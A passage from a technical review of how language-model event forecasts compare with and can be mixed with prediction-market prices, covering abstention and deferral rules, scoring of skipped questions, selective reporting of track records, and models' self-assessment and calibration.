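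Mixing the models' forecasts with the market's did not help in Tao and colleagues' test, which has newer models and the best protection against leaks. Across all forecast dates, the market scored 0.199 and the average of four models from mid-2026 scored 0.224. Giving that average a weight of 0.2 in the mix produced a score of 0.200, and a weight of 0.5 produced 0.205. These scores imply that the best weight is close to zero. The scores for the last forecast before each event imply a slightly negative weight.

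| | Reference | Model alone | Mixture | Model's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, nine sources | 0.0757 | 0.0946 | 0.0732 | Varies by source and date |
| Alur and colleagues, actively traded markets | 0.1106 | 0.1258 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| *Forecasting Future Language*, earnings calls | 0.1402 | 0.1470 | 0.1392 | 0.30 |
| Tao and colleagues, short-term markets | 0.199 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

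Only 144 questions in Tao and colleagues' test had resolved, so the standard error of the best weight is roughly 0.2. The result across all dates is therefore compatible with a true weight of 0.3 as well as zero. The models were about as well calibrated as the market but had only half its resolution, so recalibrating them would not have closed the gap. The large share of sports questions also left the models little to add.

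### A preprint that finds almost nothing

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports the broadest negative result. It covers about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. For each language model and prompt, Vaticinus Research fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone and another that also uses the language model's forecast. The improvement in the average log score measures how much the forecast adds. After a correction for overfitting, the improvement averages about 0.001, with no sign of an increase over two years of new models.

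An improvement of 0.001 is equivalent to learning that an event priced at 50% really has a 52% chance. At that price, it corresponds to a Brier gain of 0.0005, a fifth of the gain Tiwari and colleagues found. Vaticinus Research reports an improvement of 0.09 for 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round, equivalent to learning that an event priced at 50% really has a 71% chance.

Vaticinus Research builds its own forecasting systems. A company with a specialized product would benefit from a finding that ordinary models add nothing and a suggestion that research matters more than scale. The preprint names no individual authors, but the data are public and Vaticinus Research says it has released its code, so other researchers can check the calculations.

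The average is believable for the forecasts it covers, but they are narrower in scope than the title suggests. Most came from ForecastBench's standard runs of each model, usually without live search and often with the price in the prompt. The average includes models as old as GPT-3.5, and each model was assessed separately, whereas Tiwari and colleagues combined four models and used different weights for different sources. More elaborate systems from outside teams, many of which can search, had a higher average of 0.004. They no longer lead the standard runs when the single best round is excluded, so the preprint doesn't settle whether the systems now at the top of ForecastBench add anything to the price.

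The preprint's description of its prices as "liquid" is also misleading. Its references include Manifold, Metaculus and INFER, and the last two have no trading. Tiwari and colleagues found clear gains on Manifold and INFER, so hard-to-beat markets don't fully explain the low average.

The claim about scaling is weaker. Early rounds had about 250 resolved market questions, but those from 2026 had only 40 to 100, so the newest models, which matter most, have the least data. With 50 questions, the correction for overfitting is 0.01, ten times the effect that Vaticinus Research is trying to measure. For models released in 2026, the corrected improvement averages −0.0024. The true value cannot be negative, because one can always ignore a useless forecast, so the apparent decline must be at least partly noise.

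The comparison with superforecasters uses 56 questions from a single round. Each person answered about 28 of them, which is very few for fitting a model with two predictors, and Vaticinus Research acknowledges that it could not check the human result on held-out questions as it did for the language models. The analysis also appears to use the ten-day-old price instead of the due-date price, although superforecasters could look up newer prices and news, which most of the models could not do. On these questions, the superforecasters' median forecast beat the price by 0.044 on the Brier score. Dominus compared the same group with the due-date price, on a nearly identical number of questions, and found an advantage of only 0.017.

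### Choosing a model to add

The model at the top of a leaderboard does not necessarily help improve a market price. Vaticinus Research points out that subtracting the market's score from every model's score on the same questions leaves the models' order unchanged. A ranking by "edge over the market" is still a ranking by accuracy. In the July 2024 round, the price scored 0.069 and beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100, and its estimated contribution beyond the price was about zero.

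Ranking models by the information they add to the reference forecast is better in principle, but one round provides far too little data to do it reliably. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions in half at random and ranked the models on both halves. The two rankings by Brier score correlated at 0.87 on average. The rankings by added information correlated at only 0.09, so a model that seemed to add the most on one half was hardly more likely than any other to do so on the other half.

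More accurate models may have less to add to a reference forecast. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and colleagues in which the more accurate language models agreed more closely with human crowds. Their own experiment shows that weaker forecasters can contribute when their errors differ. In 11 of 16 groups of language models on ForecastBench, at least one pair of weaker models, combined using weights learned from earlier data, did at least as well as the group's strongest model. Luck probably helped, because each group's result was the best of about 70 pairs. The reference was also another language model, not a market.

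A weaker forecast can also add nothing to a stronger one, even when the weaker one comes from a market. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) uses a statistical forecast as the reference instead of the usual market forecast. It mixes forecasts from 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalizations with the FluSight ensemble, which combines many teams' disease models. The markets scored worse than most of the individual teams, and the mixture with the best Brier score gave the markets zero weight.

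## Rules for abstaining and for deferring

A mixture uses both forecasts on every question, but some users need a forecast from a single source, so they need a rule for when to use the model's. The model can abstain when its own expected error is high, or defer when the reference's expected error is lower than its own. Abstention rules are older and simpler, and several recent language-model systems use them to decide when to hand a case to someone else. However, abstention rules often give the wrong answer for a person who already has a good forecast.

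### Chow's rule

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with starting the formal analysis of abstention in 1957. In the basic setting, a classifier either labels a case or rejects it. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one, and a fixed amount c for rejecting the case. Chow's rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, is to reject when the probability of the most likely label is 1 − c or less. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.1 for ordering a further test, a program should offer a diagnosis only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

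The same reasoning applies to any loss, including those used to score probability forecasts, which aren't simply right or wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss exceeds the penalty for abstaining. A forecaster that believes its own forecast f expects a Brier score of f(1 − f). If the penalty is 0.10, it should abstain when f is between about 11% and 89%. It should never abstain if the penalty is 0.25, because f(1 − f) is never higher than that.

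When the penalty for abstaining is unknown, as it often is, one can instead set a maximum average loss and answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the average loss. Franc and colleagues proved that these two versions and the one with a known penalty lead to the same strategy, in which the model answers only the questions whose expected loss is below a threshold. The versions differ only in how the threshold is chosen.

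### The risk-coverage curve

A model's selective risk is its average loss on the questions it answers. A risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) attributes to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), shows selective risk at each level of coverage. Suppose a calibrated model gives 97% on a quarter of its questions, 90% on another quarter, 75% on another and 55% on the rest.

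| Forecasts the model gives | Coverage | Selective risk (expected Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 25% | 0.029 |
| 97% and 90% | 50% | 0.060 |
| 97%, 90% and 75% | 75% | 0.102 |
| All | 100% | 0.139 |

The area under the curve is the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage. Averaging the four rows gives an area of roughly 0.082. If the model had ranked its questions at random, every row and the area would be 0.139.

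A model can achieve a small area by answering accurately or by ranking its answers well. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) separates these two effects by also computing the area for a perfect ranking, which puts every wrong answer last. Its model has an area of 0.0128, of which 0.0100 is due to imperfect ranking.

The curve contains no information about the reference. If a market gave the same forecasts as the model in the table, the model would still score 0.029 at 25% coverage, but its forecasts would add no information for anyone who could see the market.

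### A guarantee on selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to choose the confidence threshold so that the error rate stays below a target with high probability. The method takes a trained classifier, a score for its confidence and a fresh sample of labeled cases. It sorts the cases by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. At each one, it counts the errors among the answered cases and calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. The aim is to find the threshold that lets the classifier answer the most cases while keeping this upper bound below the target.

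On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the target was an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% probability. The classifier answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder ImageNet set, with five guesses allowed per image, a classifier could answer almost 60% of the images with a guaranteed error rate of 2%.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is uncalibrated or simply poor, but it requires the labeled cases to be independent draws from the same population as the future ones. Forecasting questions rarely meet this requirement, because many depend on the same few events, and next year's questions will be about different circumstances.

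The guarantee also treats each answer as either right or wrong. If a classifier makes no errors, 149 answers are enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate at a fixed threshold is under 2%. Brier scores need a more general bound for averages, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 15,000 independent questions to show with the same confidence that the true average is no more than 0.01 worse than the observed one. The difference between two forecasters' Brier scores can run from −1 to 1, so it requires about 60,000. These bounds are conservative, but they show why a guarantee for an image classifier doesn't easily extend to a claim of beating a market.

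*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to language models that answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The method corrects the stated confidence using held-out questions, then hands a question to a human if the corrected figure is below a threshold. The certificate covers only the answers the model keeps, not what the human does with the other questions.

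### Learning to defer

When a system abstains, someone else usually has to decide, and that person can be wrong too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing the non-pigmented kind. An abstention rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the program should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

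Madras and colleagues call the alternative "learning to defer", and they proved that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the other decision-maker has the same loss on every case. A prediction market doesn't meet this condition, because its expected loss varies between questions. If its prices are calibrated, its expected Brier score is 0.25 on a question priced at 50% and less than 0.01 on one priced at 99.5%.

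The best rule is to defer when the other party's expected loss on this case is lower. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives this rule for classification, where the model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The expert may have information that the model lacks, so the model has to estimate how often the expert is right on cases that look like this one.

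Training a network to follow this rule directly is hard. The natural objective is the number of errors made by whoever ends up deciding. A small change to the network usually alters no decisions, so this number stays flat and then jumps, which leaves gradient-based training with nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total share of 1 among all the answers, and training minimizes

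−ln(share for the correct answer) − [1 if the expert is right, else 0] × ln(share for "defer").

Suppose the model's best answer is right 70% of the time on some type of case, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the best answer gets a share of 0.7/1.8, or 39%, "defer" gets 0.8/1.8, or 44%, and the other answers get the remaining 17%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system correctly defers. The shares always have the same order as the underlying probabilities, so minimizing this smooth substitute leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

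Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a classifier with limited capacity concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly. Someone choosing between an existing language model and a market can't do this, but has an easier problem. They can score both forecasts on every resolved question, so they can fit a regression that predicts the difference in Brier scores from what was known beforehand. They then defer to the reference if the predicted difference favors it.

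### Absolute and relative confidence

An abstention rule depends on how likely the model is to be right (absolute confidence), while a deferral rule depends on how the model compares with the reference on the same question (relative confidence). The table has four equally common cases. The confidence rule uses the model's forecast if f(1 − f) is below 0.10 and the market's otherwise.

| Model | Market | True chance | Model's expected Brier score | Market's expected Brier score | Confidence rule uses | Better source |
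|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99% | 99% | 0.0103 | 0.0099 | Model | Market |
| 97% | 85% | 95% | 0.0479 | 0.0575 | Model | Model |
| 55% | 80% | 60% | 0.2425 | 0.2800 | Market | Model |
| 55% | 50% | 50% | 0.2525 | 0.2500 | Market | Market |

If the model gives 97% and the market 99%, the model is right to be confident, but it should defer because the market's forecast is better. If the model gives 55% and the market 80%, the model's forecast should stand even though the model is very unsure, because the market is too high. The market alone has an average score of 0.1494, where lower is better. The confidence rule, which uses the model's forecast only when the model is confident, improves this only to 0.1471. It does worse than using the model every time (0.1383) because it discards the model's forecast in cases like the second, where the model helps most. Always using the better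 source gives 0.1376.

Better calibration would not fix this, because the model in the table is already calibrated. Events to which it gives 97% happen 97% of the time, and events to which it gives 55% happen 55% of the time. Looking at both forecasts isn't always enough to tell which is better either. If the true chance in the third case were 75% instead of 60%, both forecasts would be unchanged, but the market would be ahead by 0.0375, the same as the model's lead in the table.

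*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that the first model's absolute confidence is good enough for deciding when to defer if ranking cases by its chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how much more likely it is to be right than the second model. This happens, for instance, when the second model has the same chance of being right on every case.

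In TimeSeek, models did best relative to the prediction market when its price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. If a model tends to be confident about the same questions as the market, a rule that defers to the market when the model is unsure will mostly defer where the model compares best and use the model where it compares worst.

Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small image classifier trained on all the categories in ImageNet and a larger one that specialized in dogs. Switching to the larger classifier whenever the small one had low confidence worked poorly, because the larger one often did worse on pictures of anything other than dogs. A rule that compared the two models' confidence did much better. When the larger classifier was also trained on all the categories, this rule had little advantage.

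Confidence rules also waste effort by deferring cases that nobody can predict. A model will be unsure whether a share price will rise next week, but an expert will be unsure too, so paying for a second forecast is pointless. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small networks that learned to keep such cases instead of deferring them. These learned rules can overfit, however. In one experiment, a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did much better on its training cases than on new ones. Forecasters have far fewer resolved questions than ImageNet has pictures, so it makes sense to start with a rule that has only a few categories.

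### Deferral with language models

Recent results look better when researchers count only the mistakes the model avoids. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a system that runs a language model on a local device and defers to the user on the questions where the model is least certain. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system deferred 8.7% of questions and removed 32% of the wrong answers, nearly four times as many as random deferral would. But a wrong answer counts as removed once the question goes to the user, even if the user cannot answer it.

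*Calibrated Evidence Inference* also measures accuracy after a small model hands prompts to a larger one, Gemma 4 31B. On 1,218 test prompts, the small model alone was right 92.7% of the time and Gemma 87.5%. Handing over the 10% of prompts on which the small model was least confident raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, a net gain of eight prompts that could easily be due to chance. Handing over half lowered it to 87.7%. A perfect rule would have handed over only the 37 prompts that the small model got wrong and Gemma got right, reaching 95.7%. For a version of the small model trained on the full data, even the 10% handover reduced accuracy, from 94.1% to 92.9%.

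*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 3,957 items from eight datasets covering tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three people, voting without AI help, were right on 62.5% of the items, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either the group or the AI gives it, would reach 78.0%.

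Real routers captured almost none of the possible gain from choosing between the humans and the AI. Shi and colleagues tried choosing whichever side was more confident, switching to the humans when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and predicting each side's accuracy from both confidence scores. They compared these policies across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even the policy with the best test results for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

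But the 78.0% overstates what any router could achieve. If two people answer yes/no questions by tossing separate coins, each is right half the time. A perfect router would get 75% from them, but nobody could know in advance which coin to trust. Similarly, in the rate-cut example, choosing whichever forecast turned out closer would give an expected Brier score of 0.175, compared with 0.2425 for the model, and that whole gap comes from knowing the outcome.

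Weak confidence signals are also part of the problem. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence doesn't work for deciding when to defer on brain scans. But even a good signal would often measure only a model's own chance of success, not whether deferring would improve the result. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), for example, an AI agent decides whether to pass a task to a stronger model by estimating how likely it is to eventually succeed itself. This absolute confidence works only as long as the stronger model doesn't struggle with the same tasks.

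### Estimating the reference's loss

Forecasting has an advantage over many other uses of deferral because the outcome becomes known whoever made the forecast, and a market price is usually free to look up. One can therefore keep scoring both the model and the reference forecaster on every question, including those on which the model deferred. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), by contrast, a system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to a human expert, and every such question lengthens the expert's queue.

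Human experts are different because they charge for forecasts, and a system sees only the forecasts it pays for. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*. Their system consults an expert when the expert's expected squared error plus the fee is lower than its own expected squared error. It learns from an archive of past forecasts how the experts' forecasts move together, so paying for one expert's forecast also improves its estimates of the others. The system had a lower average cost than eight alternatives on three real datasets. On one of them, the share of rounds in which it consulted an expert fell from 100% to zero as the fee rose.

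In that study, each outcome arrives before the next decision, but event forecasts can take months to resolve, and the early outcomes are a biased sample. A question such as "Will this happen by December 31?" can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a true chance of 30%, and the market gives 30% while the model gives 40%. By midyear about 15 events have happened, and on those questions the model's Brier score is 0.36 and the market's is 0.49. A deferral rule based on this record would switch to the model, although the market has the lower expected score over all 100 questions, 0.21 compared with 0.22.

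Counting a question only after its deadline, even if the answer came earlier, removes the bias toward early answers. Tiwari and colleagues use only outcomes already known, which leaves this bias in place.

The reference also changes over time. A market can become harder to beat as more people trade, or easier if its best traders leave. Older results then become misleading, but using only recent ones leaves fewer questions. With the standard deviation of 0.25 estimated earlier for toss-ups, 100 recent questions give a standard error of 0.025, ten times the gain that Tiwari and colleagues found from mixing. Montreuil and colleagues handle change with a model that switches between several regimes with different error patterns, but this needs a long archive that includes similar changes.

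With so little data, the estimate should start from the model's usual advantage on other kinds of question. Suppose a model has beaten the market by an average of 0.02 on 50 questions of one kind, with the same standard deviation of 0.25. On other kinds, its true advantage averages −0.005 and typically varies by about 0.01. Combining this with the 50 results gives an estimate of about −0.003, so the model should still defer to the market. The 150-question minimum in Tiwari and colleagues' method is a cruder safeguard against small samples.

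Lee and colleagues propose a rule that chooses between forecasting directly, searching the web first and deferring to the market. Treating search as optional makes sense because it made some of their models' forecasts worse, but adding a third option requires estimating one more expected loss from the same limited record.

### Choosing one forecast or mixing two

Deferral discards one of the forecasts, which is wasteful if both contain useful information. If a share w of the disagreement d is justified, the expected loss from choosing the better source exceeds that of the best mixture by d² times the square of the smaller of w and 1 − w. This difference is largest when w is one half and almost disappears when w is close to 0 or 1. For the 15-point disagreement in the rate-cut example, it is at most 0.0056.

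Mixing the two forecasts should be the default when both are free and there is enough data to estimate the weights. With too little data, deferring to the reference forecaster is safer.

Cost can also be a reason to choose one forecast instead of mixing two. A mixture needs both forecasts for every question, while a deferral rule can make the choice from the question alone, so only one forecast has to be bought. If an improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score is worth $100 to a company and a panel of experts charges $50, the panel is worth hiring only when it is expected to improve the score by more than 0.005.

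Some organizations need a forecast that a particular person or institution can explain. A health agency may have to defend in public a 67% chance of an outbreak that is a weighted average of an epidemiologist's 70% and a model's 55%. The epidemiologist can give reasons for 70%, and the model's developer can show how the model produced 55%, but nobody believes the chance is 67%. The agency could still explain how it chose the weights, so this is a reason to prefer a single source only where accountability requires a named forecaster.

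Sometimes the forecasts can't be averaged. If one source predicts that a storm will hit the northern port and another predicts the southern port, sending the relief ship halfway between them helps neither port. One can still average the probabilities that the sources assign to each port, but not when a source supplies only a recommended destination.

### How scoring rules treat silence

Any contest that lets forecasters skip questions needs a rule for scoring the ones they skip, and this rule determines which forecasters do well. The next table gives the expected average Brier score for three strategies in each of the four cases from the earlier table.

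| Treatment of skipped questions | Answer only the 97% cases | Answer everything | Answer only when better than the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the average | 0.0291 | 0.1383 | 0.1452 |
| Count them as forecasts of 50% | 0.1396 | 0.1383 | 0.1976 |
| Count them as the market's forecast | 0.1471 | 0.1383 | 0.1376 |

Leaving skipped questions out of the score rewards forecasters for picking easy ones. A forecaster that correctly identifies every question on which it beats the market gets the worst score of the three, because one of the questions it answers is close to a coin toss.

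Counting a skipped question as a 50% forecast removes the incentive to skip. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.25 for abstaining, under which a forecaster that believes its own forecasts never expects to gain by abstaining. The rule is a reasonable way to get every forecaster to answer every question, but it penalizes a model for deferring to a market that is much more accurate than a 50% forecast. The model can avoid the penalty by copying the market price, but then its record no longer shows which forecasts are its own.

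Filling in the market's forecast when a model abstains makes abstaining equivalent to deferring. A model then gains by answering exactly when its expected loss is lower than the market's, and recognizing those cases is the ability we want to measure. It also gains nothing by submitting a copied price as its own forecast. For this to work, the contest has to record the price at a fixed time, such as the deadline for answering.

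The effect of giving zero points for a skipped question depends on the scale. On the raw Brier scale, zero is a perfect score, so the best strategy would be to skip every question. If zero is the score a 50% forecast earns, skipping a question is equivalent to forecasting 50%. If the score is the forecaster's lead over the market, zero means a tie, so skipping is equivalent to submitting the market's forecast.

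That last equivalence holds only if the contest adds up the leads over all questions. If it averages them over answered questions, a forecaster does better by answering only the question where it expects its biggest lead. In the four cases, the model has an expected lead of 0.0375 on one question and 0.0096 on another. Answering both raises the total to 0.0471 but lowers the average from 0.0375 to 0.0236.

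A minimum coverage requirement limits this kind of selection but doesn't remove the incentive for it. With a minimum of 50%, the model can still answer just the two 97% cases and score 0.0291. With a minimum of 75%, it must add one of the 55% cases, which raises its score to about 0.10. That is still well below the 0.1383 it would get for answering everything, even though the model hasn't become any more accurate.

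### How selective entry inflates a track record

Someone with no forecasting ability can build an impressive record by answering only questions where the market price is near 97% and copying that price. If the market is calibrated, their average Brier score will be about 0.03. They would appear far ahead of the market, which averaged 0.077 on ForecastBench, but would have no lead when both are scored on the same questions.

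Selection can also distort a comparison when both forecasters answer the same questions. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score against the market of +0.301 on toss-ups, which were 17% of the price observations, but −0.068 over all observations. A company could advertise the first number and truthfully say that its model had abstained on the rest. If the model had instead deferred to the market on everything except toss-ups, its average gain over all observations would have been about 0.013, and such gains usually shrink on new data.

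Choosing which results to report after seeing the scores can make a model appear to have an advantage when it has none. Suppose a model is exactly as accurate as the market and answers ten questions in each of ten subjects. If the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.065, about the spread in the superforecasters' results against the market, the model's best subject will show an average lead of about 0.03. That is larger than the superforecasters' estimated lead of 0.017.

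Researchers can measure selection properly with a relative risk-coverage curve, which shows the average difference in loss from the reference at each level of coverage. Tiwari and colleagues computed one for their mixture. When they ranked questions by how often the models had beaten the reference in similar past cases, the average gain across coverage levels was 0.0050 per question kept, compared with 0.0025 for a random ranking. So past results helped identify the questions where the mixture was most useful. But a gain of 0.0050 on half the questions is only 0.0025 when averaged over all of them, the same as the mixture gained without selection. Selection adds to the total only if the mixture would have done worse than the reference on the questions left out.

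A trustworthy record has to include the questions the model did not answer. The developer can publish in advance the rule for choosing which questions to answer, then log each question the model is given, the time, the reference's forecast and whether the model answered. Anyone can then use the reference's forecast wherever the model did not answer and calculate what following the rule would have gained.

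## Whether models can judge when they hold the advantage

A deferral rule fitted to past results needs only forecasts from the model. Having the model judge for itself when it holds the advantage would be more convenient, because a track record takes months to build and a new kind of question has none. The only published direct test of this ability in forecasting models used four small ones. Their self-assessments were slightly better than chance but worse than a fitted rule. The evidence on stronger models covers related abilities, mostly in question answering and coding.

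### Three things a model could know

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads and to a vote passing in a parliament it knows little about. Nobody can improve on the first forecast, but someone who follows the parliament could probably improve on the second. A model can therefore give its best estimate of how likely an event is without knowing how reliable that estimate is. Reliability depends on (f − q)², the part of the expected Brier score that a better forecaster could remove.

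Whether the model is more reliable than the reference also depends on the reference's squared error, (g − q)², which the model cannot work out from knowledge of itself. Suppose the model knows that its forecasts about central banks are typically off by ten percentage points. It should defer to a market typically off by five points, but not to one typically off by fifteen.

If the two errors are independent and nothing else is known about the event, the justified share of the disagreement is

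w = b² ÷ (a² + b²),

where a is the model's typical error and b is the reference's. With a at ten points, w is 0.20 against the better market and 0.69 against the worse one. For the 15-point disagreement in the rate-cut example, the model's expected advantage is then −0.0135 in one case and +0.0087 in the other. The model's knowledge of itself is identical in both. What differs is the market, so the model would need to know things like how many people trade there, how recently the price moved and how accurate similar prices have been.

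*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) takes the term "overplacement" from psychological work by Moore and Healy, who use it for a mistaken belief about how one compares with other people. The paper adapts their experiment by having language models answer questions in the role of people with different levels of expertise and state their confidence in each role. This compares a model with its own imitation of an expert, so a model could do well on the test without having any information about a real market.

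### Asking models to rate themselves against the reference

Tiwari and colleagues tested comparative self-assessment on the four models in their mixture. They showed each model its own forecast and one from "an external source", and asked for the "probability that your forecast will have lower squared error than the external forecast". For each model and question, they recorded whether the model won, meaning that its squared error was lower than the reference's.

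The researchers measured how well each signal separated wins from losses by its area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the signal was higher for a randomly chosen win than for a randomly chosen loss, with ties counting as half. A useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC depends only on how the signal ranks wins and losses, so a model that gave itself a 98% chance before every win and 97% before every loss would have a perfect AUC, even though its estimates before losses would be far too high.

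| Signal | AUC on its own | AUC after fitting to past results |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, gpt-oss-20b | 0.488 | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence, gpt-oss-120b | 0.463 | 0.572 |
| Stated confidence, Llama 8B | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| Stated confidence, Llama 70B | 0.474 | 0.560 |
| Sharpness of the forecast | 0.552 | 0.562 |
| Disagreement | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Comparative self-assessment | 0.594 | 0.611 |
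| Rule combining comparative signals | – | 0.681 |

Ordinary stated confidence was useless for telling when a model held the advantage, and for three of the four models it did slightly worse than chance. Comparative self-assessment did better (0.594), but hardly better than disagreement (0.589), which needs no judgment from the model. Tiwari and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. If each of their 4,119 groups of related questions counts as one observation, the standard error is roughly 0.01, so comparative self-assessment is clearly better than chance but not clearly better than disagreement.

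The rule fitted to past results reached an AUC of 0.681. If the signal's values for wins and losses followed two bell curves of equal width, their centers would be about a third of a standard deviation apart at an AUC of 0.594 and two-thirds apart at 0.681, so the curves would overlap a great deal in both cases.

The comparison between introspection and experience was uneven because the fitted rule used the source of each reference forecast, which the model was never given. The prompt didn't specify whether the reference was Polymarket or a statistical formula. Access to the source probably explains much of the improvement in the stated-confidence rows, since those signals contained almost no information themselves. A model given the market's name and trading volume might rate itself more accurately.

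### Winning is not the same as having an advantage

The target of the test is also questionable. On a yes/no question, the higher forecast wins if the event happens and the lower one wins if it doesn't. The model's chance of winning therefore depends on which side of the reference its forecast is on but not on how far away it is, while its expected advantage depends on both.

| Reference | Model | True chance | Model's chance of winning | Model's expected advantage |
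|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 60% | 40% | +0.0075 |
| 95% | 85% | 88% | 12% | +0.0040 |
| 95% | 99% | 96% | 96% | −0.0008 |

The better forecast usually loses in the rate-cut example and loses 96% of the time in the last row. The two measures rank the forecasts in opposite order whenever the true chance lies between 50% and the midpoint of the two forecasts.

A signal can predict wins very well even if it contains no information about relative skill. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reference gives 90% on every question, while the model gives 95% or 85% at random. The model's expected score is worse by 0.0025 on every question. But it wins 90% of the time when it gives 95% and 10% of the time when it gives 85%, so the signal "the model is above the reference" has an AUC of 0.90. Anyone who relied on the model when that signal was present would get a worse expected score on every one of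 those questions.

The models in the test could have used the same shortcut. If the reference's probability g is taken as correct, the model's chance of winning is g when its forecast is higher than the reference's and 1 − g when it is lower. Tiwari and colleagues don't report an AUC for this rule, but one can estimate it. Suppose the reference forecasts are calibrated, with half of them 3 percentage points from certainty, a quarter 10 points away and a quarter 25 points away. Their expected Brier score is then 0.084, close to the reference's 0.076 in the study. The rule's AUC is about 0.75 if the model is always closer to 50% than the reference, and about 0.91 if it is closer on four questions out of five. Both are higher than any AUC in the table of signals. The models apparently failed to draw a simple conclusion from the numbers in the prompt, and even an AUC of 0.681 is unimpressive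 for predicting wins.

Tiwari and colleagues' relative risk-coverage curves, described in the previous section, are a more useful test because they measure gains in score. Ranking questions at random gave an average gain of 0.0025 per question kept. Ranking them by stated confidence (with its direction learned from past results) gave 0.0029, comparative self-assessment gave 0.0037, and the rule fitted to past results gave 0.0050. The fitted rule beat stated confidence by 0.0021 (95% confidence interval 0.0014 to 0.0028). Self-assessment improved on a random ranking by about half as much as the fitted rule did. However, these gains come from mixing in all four models, so they don't show that any one model could tell when its own forecast should replace the reference's.

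Tiwari and colleagues also list an "oracle" ranking with a gain of 0.0064, but they never define it. Until someone explains what information the oracle used, its gain isn't a meaningful upper limit for judging the fitted rule. The oracle is very unlikely to be a ranking that uses the outcomes to put the largest gains first. The gains had a standard deviation of about 0.038, and if they were roughly normally distributed, such a ranking would average about 0.037, nearly six times the oracle's figure.

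### A revised forecast as a self-assessment

There is a simpler way to find out whether a model thinks it has the advantage. One can show it the reference's forecast and ask for a new probability, h. The model's implied expected advantage for its original forecast is

(g − h)² − (f − h)².

If a model moves from 55% to 60% after seeing the market's 70%, the revision implies that its original forecast was better than the market's by 0.0075. A move to 65% would imply that the market's forecast was better by the same amount. Unlike a win probability, the revised forecast h accounts for the size of the disagreement, and a person can use it directly.

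Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the reference's forecast and had them forecast again from scratch. If we treat the new forecasts as revisions, the models kept 57% of their average disagreement with the reference, although the best weight on their independent forecasts was only about 13%. This is fairly serious overplacement. The comparison is rough, because the models weren't revising their earlier forecasts and an average gap can hide large differences between questions.

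### Calibration of stronger models on event forecasts

Research on stronger forecasting models has mostly tested calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, received each question with its description, answered "yes" or "no", and rated their confidence in "yes" from 0 to 100.

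Nel reports that all five models were overconfident and that only Claude did better than always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes". Nel also found that GPT-5.2 was the worst calibrated despite its long reasoning. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude. Of the events to which GPT-5.2 apparently gave a probability above 90%, only 34% happened.

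The results for GPT-5.2 are probably wrong. It answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability of "yes" below 50% only once. Most likely, it reported confidence in its own answer, so that "no, 95%" entered the analysis as a 95% chance of "yes". Another of Nel's tables supports this, as it implies that GPT-5.2's answers were right about 72% of the time when its confidence was above 90%. Reading the numbers as confidence in its answers lowers its Brier score from 0.433 to about 0.25, close to the constant forecast's 0.24. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. KalshiBench therefore doesn't establish that longer reasoning harms calibration.

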